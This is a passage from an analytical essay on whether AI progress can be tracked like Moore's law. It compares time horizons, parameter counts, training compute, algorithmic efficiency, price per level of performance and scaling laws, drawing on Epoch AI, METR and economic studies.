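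METR says that an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate jobs. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. When METR's researchers judged the models' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, they found substantially lower performance.

### Can a horizon be split into causes?

Time horizons are measured in hours, but they don't add up the way hours or transistors do. Two models with 4-hour horizons don't make a team with an 8-hour horizon. METR makes a similar point about tasks. A long task in METR's sense is one where each step depends on what happened before, such as debugging a system in which every repair exposes a new fault. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work.

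Moore could still have used a quantity that doesn't add, because he split the growth in components into factors that multiply: larger chips, finer lines and cleverer layouts. The nearest equivalent for time horizons is a count of failures, for which Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
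| Repeated actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The table suggests that models learned to stop repeating their mistakes. It doesn't show how much this lengthened their horizons, because o1's failures were on harder tasks.

That calculation is possible if success has a half-life. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its success rate then halves with each additional T minutes of task length, where T is its 50% horizon. Halving the rate of mistakes doubles the horizon. If different kinds of mistake occur independently, their rates add up, so a developer could calculate how much removing each kind would lengthen the horizon, as Moore could for his three causes. For the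 GPT-4 failures, removing the repeated actions would cut the rate by 12/31 and lengthen the horizon by a factor of 31/19, or 1.6, which is 0.7 of a doubling.

The data don't fit this model well enough to use it that way. It predicts an 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but the measured gap is four to six times. It also assumes that failure is a matter of chance, independent on each attempt. METR runs each AI model six times on a task, so on tasks near the horizon only about 3 per cent should end in six successes or six failures. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, and failed every time on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 AI models: in 83 per cent of the sets of attempts, every attempt had the same result, compared with about 60 per cent if the attempts had been independent.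 Most failures therefore depend on which task the AI model is given, and a list of tasks it can't do doesn't translate into a number of doublings.

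## Can AI's inputs be counted the way transistors were?

Moore counted something that goes into a chip, so the closest match to his variable may be something that goes into an AI model, rather than a measure of what AI systems can do, such as a test score or time horizon. Two candidates are the number of parameters in a model and the number of arithmetic operations its developer uses to train it. Both are whole numbers with a true zero.

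### Parameters

A model's parameters are roughly comparable to a chip's components, and anyone who has the model's file can count them exactly. For a few years, models also improved as the count grew, much as chips had. OpenAI went from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 in 2019 to 175 billion in GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 was much better at nearly everything.

In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, a quarter of the 280 billion in its earlier model Gopher. It trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Gopher on 300 billion. The arithmetic needed for training grows with parameters multiplied by tokens, so the two models needed similar amounts. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU and Gopher scored 60. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. The parameter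 count therefore halved twice in a year when the models got better.

The parameter count also stopped having one obvious value. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. Both are reasonable counts, because the larger number determines how much memory the model needs and the smaller one determines how much arithmetic it does. They differ by a factor of 18, or just over four doublings, whereas counting components instead of transistors on a memory chip changes the total by one doubling.

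How parameter count relates to quality also depends on a model's design. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. Dense models, which use every parameter for every token, were the cheapest way to get a low score but levelled off at about 60 per cent, and only mixture-of-experts models scored higher. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an expert has to reach a certain size to be useful. They also warn that the mixture models were often newer, so better data or training may explain part of the difference.

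Customers of a closed AI model send it text and get text back, but they can't look inside it. OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count but withheld GPT-4's in 2023, and most developers of closed models now do the same.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. These operations are additions and multiplications of numbers with fractional parts. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same amount of training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, more compute is fundamentally what allows AI to advance, though algorithms and data also matter.

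People estimate training compute by multiplying four numbers:

compute = chips × speed × time × utilisation

A chip's speed is the maximum number of operations it can do each second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, makes a good example because Meta published the details. Training took 30.84 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips, or about what 16,000 chips can do in 80 days. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If the chips had always run at full speed, the total would have been

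30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

An outsider would have to guess the utilisation. Guesses of 30 to 50 per cent give between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25.

A second method needs no data about the chips. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) gives training compute as proportional to D × P × T, where D is the size of the dataset, P the number of parameters and T the number of passes through the data. For a language model trained on its text once, each parameter needs about six operations per token. Llama has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25. This matches Meta's own figure and implies a utilisation of about 35 per cent. When a developer publishes these details, two careful people get nearly the same number, which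 is the first property on the checklist.

Compute has also grown so much that small errors in measuring it are unimportant. Douglas and Verstyuk quote an estimate that the compute used for landmark models doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010 and every six months from 2010 to 2022. A separate line of very large models, which began in late 2015 at 100 to 1,000 times the compute of the earlier trend, doubled every ten months. As with Moore's law, the growth rate depends on the period and the systems included.

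The growth in compute can also be split between better chips and higher spending. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, starts from the six-month doubling, which means 16 times as much compute every two years. Chips become about twice as efficient over two years, so spending has to rise eightfold, or nearly threefold a year. Better chips therefore account for one of the four doublings, and higher spending accounts for the other three.

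The compute used to train the leading language models now grows about fivefold a year. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of training these models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Gundlach and colleagues use another Epoch figure, that the hardware for a given amount of computing gets 30 per cent cheaper every year, so a dollar buys 1.43 times as much (1/0.7). Multiplying 3.5 by 1.43 gives 5. Epoch's direct estimates of compute give about the same rate, though the agreement would be more convincing if a different organisation had made them.

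Most of the growth in training FLOP resembles making a chip larger rather than making its transistors smaller, because a training run with more chips performs more FLOP but also costs more.

#### What the count leaves out

Operations are also less alike than transistors. Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. An H100 does twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but FLOP counts normally treat both the same. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's training. An outsider who estimates a model's operation count from the chips and hours used, without knowing the number format, can therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

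Multiplying parameters by tokens gives an estimate of the compute used in pretraining, when a model reads a fixed collection of text. The compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the model writes many attempts at each problem, and developers rarely publish how many it writes or how long they are.

Some of the compute also moves from training to running the model. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning lets models solve new tasks largely by making longer outputs useful, and generating those outputs takes more compute every time the model is used. Two models with the same training compute can therefore use very different amounts of arithmetic to answer the same question.

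The closed frontier models of 2026 have no published estimates of training compute, because their developers do not disclose the chips, hours or token counts. The graph therefore lacks the models people most want to compare. Chip makers had no such reason for secrecy and advertised their transistor counts.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Chinchilla beat Gopher because of a better method, not more compute. The usual measure of better methods is algorithmic efficiency, or how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. To measure it, researchers choose a level of performance, train models from different years until each reaches that level, and count the operations each one needed.

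*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracks how much compute was needed to train a model to the level of AlexNet, the image-recognition model that began the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's five guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of photographs. By 2019, a model called EfficientNet could reach that level with 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient in the same period.

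The 44 is the product of two factors, fewer passes through the photographs and fewer operations in each pass.

| Model | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet needed more operations per pass than AlexNet, but so many fewer passes that it took less computation in total. This split is as clean as Moore's, but the totals are less reliable. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping it there would have cut the efficiency gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. They also smoothed the schedule that shrinks a model's adjustments during training, which hardly changed the newer models'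 final accuracy but often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

#### Efficient at what?

The larger difficulty is that efficiency can't be measured until somebody chooses a test and a target score. Hernandez and Brown also looked at commercial software for a type of optimisation problem that has an exact best answer, which serves as the test. The software doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years on the same hardware. The head of one of the software companies built the benchmark, so he had a reason to show fast progress, but whether a program has found the best answer is not a matter of judgment. A language model has no equivalent point at which it has finished, so measuring its efficiency means choosing a test and accepting all the problems of test scores.

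The method also can't measure progress on new capabilities, because if no earlier model could do a task, there is no earlier compute figure to divide by. Hernandez and Brown think new capabilities probably account for more progress than the efficiency gains they could observe. Researchers can extend scaling laws to estimate how much compute an old method would have needed, but that estimate is an extrapolation rather than a count.

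For language models, estimates of efficiency gains from 2024 to 2026 range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Korinek uses 2.5-fold, from a study led by Anson Ho. Gundlach and colleagues find about 3-fold, but for the cost of running models, not training them. The highest estimates, from 16-fold to 60-fold, measure how much less compute a later model needs to match the best model of a year or so earlier.

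Catch-up looks so fast partly because developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Developers can also train a small model for the specific test that defines the performance level. These methods do save compute for someone who wants last year's performance, but it is much less clear that they help a laboratory that is training the best model and has no better one to copy.

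#### Multiplying the two

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. Korinek multiplies a fourfold annual rise in compute by a 2.5-fold annual gain in efficiency to get a tenfold annual rise. Because the factors are multiplied, an error in either one changes the result by the same proportion.

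| Training compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×4 | ×2.5 | ×10 | ×1,000 |
| ×5 | ×3 | ×15 | ×3,375 |
| ×5 | ×6 | ×30 | ×27,000 |
| ×5 | ×60 | ×300 | ×27 million |

The second and third rows use the same figure for the countable part but different yearly rates for efficiency, both within the published range. After three years they differ by a factor of eight, or three doublings. Choosing a different chip for a graph of Moore's law could move a point by about as much, but only once, while this disagreement over a yearly rate adds another doubling every year.

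Multiplying the two also assumes that a method that saves compute at an old level of performance saves the same share at the frontier. That may be true of a general improvement, such as Chinchilla's use of more training text, but it is unlikely to be true of distillation.

### The price of fixed performance

AI's nearest equivalent to cost per transistor is the price of a fixed level of performance, which anyone can calculate from published prices and benchmark scores without knowing what is inside the model.

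Prices alone can be misleading because they don't account for model quality. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens in June 2020, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 in February 2025. The price fell 600-fold, or about fourfold a year, but Gemini 2.0 Flash is also far better, so the price of GPT-3's performance must have fallen faster.

Estimates that hold performance constant differ on how much faster the price falls. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price per token of matching an older model's score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of about 50. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated a factor of 13 in September 2026. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a fall of about 40 per cent a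 year, or a factor of about 1.7.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Models included | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | a token, at a fixed score | cheapest | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | running a whole test, at a fixed score | best value for money | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10× |
| Emberson and Roodman | answering a question, at a fixed score | cheapest | since 2023 | 13× |
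| Zhu | a token, at a fixed capability | all on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× |

#### Tokens or answers

A token is a poor unit of work because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task, and reasoning models use especially many. If the price of a token falls tenfold but the new model writes five times as many, an answer costs half as much as before. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied each model's prices by the tokens it used on the test, and they give this as one reason their figure is lower than Epoch's 2025 figure. The other reasons they give are that they started in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period, and that they had nearly ten times as many models for each test.

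Zhu tried to build an index of the price per completed task but could not get a usable answer. The token counts came from one set of measurements in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. All twelve resulting estimates are consistent with prices rising, falling or staying the same. Zhu withdrew a per-task result that had appeared in the first version of the paper.

#### Which level, and when

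The rate also depends on how hard the level is and how long ago somebody first reached it, as Epoch's figures for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond show.

| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
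| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

Epoch fitted a line to these prices and found that they fell by a factor of 40 a year. Using only the first and last prices gives a factor of 27 a year. Nearly all of the fall happened in the first 14 months, and the price then hardly moved for seven months. The 33 per cent threshold is also weak, because guessing scores 25 per cent. A model needs only a little luck to reach 33, and one lucky cheap model is enough to lower the line.

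Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a level of performance fell on average by 66 per cent a quarter just after a model first reached it and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. If sustained for a year, those rates would reduce the cost by factors of 75 and 4.7. They suggest, but have not tested, that whoever reaches a level first can charge a premium until competitors arrive. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7 a year for the lowest. No single rate describes all of these, so a forecaster has to know which level of performance a buyer needs.

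#### The cheapest model or the whole market

The first three estimates in the table are for buyers who always switch to the best deal. Zhu's index covers all the models on sale, as a statistical agency's would. It is a hedonic index, like Flamm's for processors, and uses capability as the feature that explains the price.

The price of an individual model falls by only about 7 per cent a year. Zhu found that the fall in the price index comes entirely from new models that are more capable than the old ones but cost about as much. The index therefore moves in steps. Half of its total fall came in two months of 2025, and it did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Flamm could forecast chip prices from the date of the next manufacturing node, but nobody could have forecast the timing of these steps in a comparable way.

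Counting only the cheapest models, however, doesn't close the gap with Emberson and Roodman. In Zhu's data, the lowest price per token for a model above the median capability of January 2025 fell by about 37 per cent a year. Above a higher bar, it fell by about 57 per cent a year, a factor of only 2.3. The rest of the difference probably comes from Emberson and Roodman's inclusion of tokens, and from the tests and the period. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest models, too few to check their result.

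Zhu's most important finding is that the measured fall in price can depend on which benchmarks make up the scale of capability. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones, and six of them show signs that models had trained on the questions. Removing those six left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but on one method of calculation it cut the yearly fall in price from 59 to 32 per cent. The price of fixed performance depends on the distances between models, not just their order, so it has the same weakness as the capability index. Price per transistor avoids this problem because transistors can be counted without a scale of quality.

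#### Splitting the fall into causes

Price has an advantage over scores and time horizons because researchers can split its fall into separate causes. Gundlach and colleagues reasoned that anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. They divided the price fall for open-weight models by the improvement in hardware and attributed the rest to better algorithms. The gap between that price fall and the one for all models then measures growing competition.

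| Cause of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | ×3.2 | ×3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | ×1.4 | ×1.4 |
| More competition | ×1.2 | ×2.5 |
| All three | ×5.3 | ×11.7 |

The first two rows agree well across the tests, and the third accounts for most of the difference. The agreement is encouraging, but each estimate is rough. The 90 per cent range for the total is 2.4 to 11.5 on GPQA Diamond and 5.3 to 25.9 on AIME, and SWE-bench Verified has too few data to show that the price fell at all. Like Moore's "cleverness", the contribution of better algorithms is whatever is left over after the measured causes.

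#### Cheaper, but not because the count rose

Shrinking transistors raised the count and lowered the cost of each one, but in AI the best models have become more expensive to run while matching older models' performance has become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on their three tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that reasoning models do better the more a user spends on running them. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

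Emberson and Roodman compared their 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices with a 1.51-fold yearly fall in computing prices between 1940 and 2001. They acknowledge that the other technologies in their comparison have market prices for more uniform products. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the AI figures before 2023 are extrapolations and that the computing series stops in 2001. The price of reaching a given test score has fallen very fast, but a buyer whose work isn't like the test may save much less.

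### Who decides how much compute to use?

A developer can raise training compute by ordering more chips or running them for longer, and it knows roughly what the total will be before training begins. It can't schedule a test score or a discovery that makes training more efficient in the same way. The work of increasing compute can also be divided, as it was for transistor count, with different companies supplying the chips, buildings and electricity.

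Each AI laboratory plans for itself how many FLOP its models will use. The semiconductor roadmaps gave suppliers and rivals the same date for each line width, but AI has no published schedule for how many FLOP a leading model should use in 2028. Suppliers have to rely on orders, contracts and whatever the laboratories choose to announce.

A compute target is also harder to pay for than a density target. An AI developer that uses five times as much training compute each year has to spend about 3.5 times as much on it. Korinek noted in 2024 that on current trends a single training run might cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. The chip industry took four decades to raise its research effort 18-fold, while the cost of a leading training run, growing 3.5-fold a year, rises by that much in less than two and a half years.

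## Can growth in inputs stand in for growth in what AI can do?

An AI developer can decide how much compute to buy, but not how good the resulting model will be. Training compute would still be a useful variable if a forecaster could watch the compute and read off the ability. An input can stand in for an output in this way under five conditions:

1. More of the input reliably gives more of the output.
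2. People know the form of the relation, such as a straight line or a power law.
3. The relation stays the same for as long as the forecast runs.
4. No other input does much of the work.
5. The relation survives when people aim for the input itself.

Transistor count was itself an input, because customers wanted speed and storage. As long as voltage fell with transistor size, the count met most of these conditions. Engineers could calculate how much faster a smaller transistor would be, and a company that aimed for a higher count got a better chip. It met the fourth condition least well, because better circuit designs added a lot of speed that the count did not predict.

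### Prediction error and compute

The best evidence that compute can stand in for capability comes from scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a perfect predictor has a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

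When researchers train models of one design with more and more compute, the loss stays close to a power law:

L = a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results. Douglas and Verstyuk report that the exponent b usually lies between 0.05 and 0.15, depending on the task, the model and the data.

Suppose b is 0.1 and a model has a loss of 2.0, which is a perplexity of 7.4. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, which brings it to 1.59, a perplexity of 4.9. Each further tenfold rise in compute cuts the loss by the same 21 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/b) times as much compute, or 1,024 times for b = 0.1, about 100 times for b = 0.15 and about a million times for b = 0.05. A fuller version of the law adds a minimum loss, because even the best model can't predict some text.

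So the returns are poor but dependable. A developer can train several small models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it. This relation between input and output is about as good as the one between transistor size and speed, but hardly anyone wants low loss for its own sake.

### From prediction error to useful ability

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, but says it is hard to determine how compute translates into capabilities. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) describes two approaches researchers have tried. One predicts the loss from compute and then converts the loss into a test score, and the other fits test scores to compute directly.

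The first route fails if two models with the same loss get different scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined models from two earlier studies and found that lower loss did not always mean better performance. Even among models with the same training and validation data, there was no predictable law in most cases. Some scores rose and then fell, some showed no trend, and some jumped. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points to tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The 2025 paper notes that better curve fitting might remove some of these irregularities.

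Some of the jumps may also come from how tests are scored. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) summarises two studies from 2022, which found that nobody could predict the abilities of large models from those of small ones, and later studies that attributed this to the choice of metric. If a model must get ten steps right in a row to answer a question, and its accuracy on each step improves smoothly from 60 to 70, 80 and 90 per cent, its score on the question goes from 0.6 to 2.8, 10.7 and 34.9 per cent. Somebody who sees only the scores will think that the ability appeared suddenly.

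*Small-Scale Experiments* reports the most encouraging result, that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size and design, as long as they were pretrained on the same data. Loss could then stand in for capability if developers didn't keep changing the data. But data may be one of the main things they improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the progress usually credited to algorithms might come from better data.

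Comparing training compute directly with test scores gives usable but rough results. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), published by Epoch AI, examines scores on the science test GPQA Diamond. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP scored little better than chance. Above that, scores rose about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, scores would climb from 25 per cent, the score for guessing, to 100 after about six tenfold increases, so the trend must level off. Newer models also scored higher than older ones trained with equal compute, and OpenAI's o1 was left out because nobody had a compute estimate for it.

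*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of evaluation results to estimate the highest scores models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, with a curve that can flatten at the top. This treats compute as setting a limit on performance rather than predicting it, which may be more realistic because a developer can always waste compute.

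### A production function and a scaling law

Douglas and Verstyuk took a longer view and asked what had driven five decades of AI research. They used a production function, the formula economists use to relate inputs to output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here L is labour, not loss, measured as the number of computer scientists and systems analysts employed in the United States. K is the country's stock of computing power in FLOP per second, which they calculated from official figures on investment and depreciation and from the price of computing. A is a scaling constant. Y is output, for which they tried six measures: yearly counts of AI papers and of AI patents, the best results in chess, language modelling and image recognition, and an index of their own. The index covers 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, and rises when someone beats a record or introduces a new benchmark.

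The value of α comes from income shares, not from a fit to these data. In theory, each input's share of income in a competitive market equals its exponent. Employees of American research and development firms receive about 80 per cent of the value the firms add, which leaves an α of 0.2 for everything else. With these exponents, doubling the computing power raises output by 15 per cent, and doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74 per cent.

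Computing power doubled about every two years, so by the formula its growth alone should have doubled output every ten. Papers and patents did double about every ten years. The formula accounts for 66 to 93 per cent of the variance in each of the six measures, which is good given that it has one free constant.

Douglas and Verstyuk's model does worse on the measures closest to what AI can do, the index and the benchmark results, which doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. They suspect this is because AI's share of all computing was growing, whereas they had assumed it was constant. Nvidia's revenue was equal to 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022. Their explanation is plausible, but it means they could measure only total computing, although the computing used for AI was what mattered. Counts of papers are also of little use for forecasting AI's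 abilities, because they measure how busy researchers are.

They then compared their α of 0.2 with the exponents of 0.05 to 0.15 from scaling laws, and took the similarity as further evidence for their formula. They acknowledge that the two describe different things. A scaling law covers one kind of model on one task, while the production function covers a whole field, including its new ideas. The exponents are also less similar than they look, because the effect of a small difference grows with compute. After a thousandfold rise in compute, output is 1.4 times as large with an exponent of 0.05 and 4 times as large with 0.2.

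### How much of a capability index does compute explain?

A forecaster today would more likely want to predict the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues estimated how it responds to compute from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models differ in size but share algorithms and data, so compute is the main thing that varies. Capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

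capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here b is the quality of the methods. The slope k averaged 0.168, ranging from 0.12 for Llama 3.1 to 0.20 for Llama 2. On the published scale, the average slope is equivalent to 9 to 11 index points for every tenfold rise in compute, and the full range to roughly 7 to 13.

If the true figure is 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, then fivefold yearly growth in compute adds 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points a year, since log₁₀ 5 is about 0.7. That is a little over a third of the roughly 15 points the index has gained each year, so the other 9.4 would have to come from somewhere else. The table repeats the calculation for other slopes, and its last column gives the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that would account for the remainder.

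| Index points per tenfold compute | Points a year from compute | Share of the 15 points | Efficiency gain needed for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.9 | 33% | ×28 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 37% | ×15 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 47% | ×6 |
| 13 | 9.1 | 61% | ×3 |

Adding algorithmic efficiency to the input side doesn't help much. Researchers calculate efficiency from performance, so effective compute matches the index partly by construction. Forecasting next year's models with effective compute also requires guessing next year's efficiency gain, and the values in the last column span a factor of ten.

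Even the share in the third column may be too high, since the models with the most compute are not always the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 on their original scale and o3 at 2.51. At their average slope, tripling the compute adds 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18 units, a fifth of the gap between the two models.

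Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they related the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to training compute, release date and developer. A tenfold rise in compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.2, enough to lift a score of 50 per cent to 69. Compute explained 32 per cent of the differences between all the models, but 88 per cent of the performance of the best model in the latest period, up from 77 per cent for the best model in the first.

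Both figures can be true. After allowing for compute, date and developer, a model near the top of the range used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. Among models of similar size, this difference in efficiency matters more than anything else, but it is small compared with the nearly 5,000-fold growth in the compute of the best models over the period.

The 88 per cent depends on which model counts as the best, however. Mertens and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an exceptionally large model. Ho and colleagues score GPT-4.5 at 2.09, below the 2.28 they give o1, which OpenAI had released earlier. If the comparison had ended with o1, compute's share would probably have been smaller.

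Compute may also deserve more credit than these calculations give it. Some improvements help large models more than small ones, so they produced big efficiency gains only because developers kept adding compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate that, of a 6,930-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2,700 came from these scale-dependent improvements and only a factor of 2.6 from improvements independent of scale. According to Epoch AI's description of the experiments behind this argument, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP than the older design it replaced, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

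If that is right, compute and methods are not really separate inputs, and a graph of compute captures much of what methods contribute. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the estimate extrapolates from them to 10^23. Epoch AI also objects that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Growth in compute can't explain those gains, but better data might.

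### Time horizons and a slowdown in compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to use compute as a stand-in. It assumes that the time horizon is a function of effective compute, and tests whether the two follow a power law by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They roughly do, over about four orders of magnitude, with an exponent of about 0.45. The relationship levels off somewhat for the largest models, but less so after a correction for models that had too little training text for their size.

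With that exponent, ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. This can be checked against Ho and colleagues, who found that one unit of capability on their scale multiplies the time horizon by e^3.69. Combined with their slope of 0.168, that gives an exponent of 0.62, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 4.2 times as long. The two estimates are encouragingly close, but the difference is large enough to matter in a forecast.

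If the horizon grows as compute to the power of 0.45, fivefold yearly growth in compute doubles the horizon about once a year. METR measured 1.8 doublings a year since 2019, and 2.8 among models released since 2023. Growth in compute for the final training run therefore leaves much of the growth in the horizon unexplained here as well.

Whitfill and colleagues argue that better methods come from experiments, which also use compute. If growth in a laboratory's total research compute determines growth in both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, halving the growth rate of research compute should halve the growth rate of the time horizon. When they also accounted for the number of researchers, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

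They applied this to OpenAI's projections of its spending, which imply slower growth after about 2028. If the trend simply continues, models reach a horizon of one month at 50 per cent success in 2029, but with the slowdown they reach it in 2033. At 80 per cent success, the delay is seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons had grown at nearly the same rate. This is thin evidence that the two are proportional, because two quantities that both grow exponentially for seven years will look proportional whether or not one causes the other. A better test is whether they speed up and slow down together. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, which buys roughly 2.6 times the compute because hardware also got cheaper. Horizons should then have grown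 about 2.6-fold in a year, but METR's trend for recent models was nearly sevenfold. The spending figures come from press reports and are uncertain, but they would have to be badly wrong to explain that gap.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, not labour, limits research, so AI systems that do research can't speed it up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models what happens without that assumption. Better AI systems help to find better algorithms, which produce better AI systems. The paper estimates that this loop would sustain an acceleration without any growth in compute or staff if each extra point on the capability index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. It puts the increase at roughly 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents, and its authors think that figure has been rising.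 If it passes 15 per cent, capability becomes one of its own inputs, and any relation fitted to past compute will underestimate future capability.

### GPT-5, run-time compute and distillation

OpenAI had trained each new numbered GPT model with roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. GPT-5 was still much better. Ho and colleagues put it at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a gap as large as a year of progress at the frontier.

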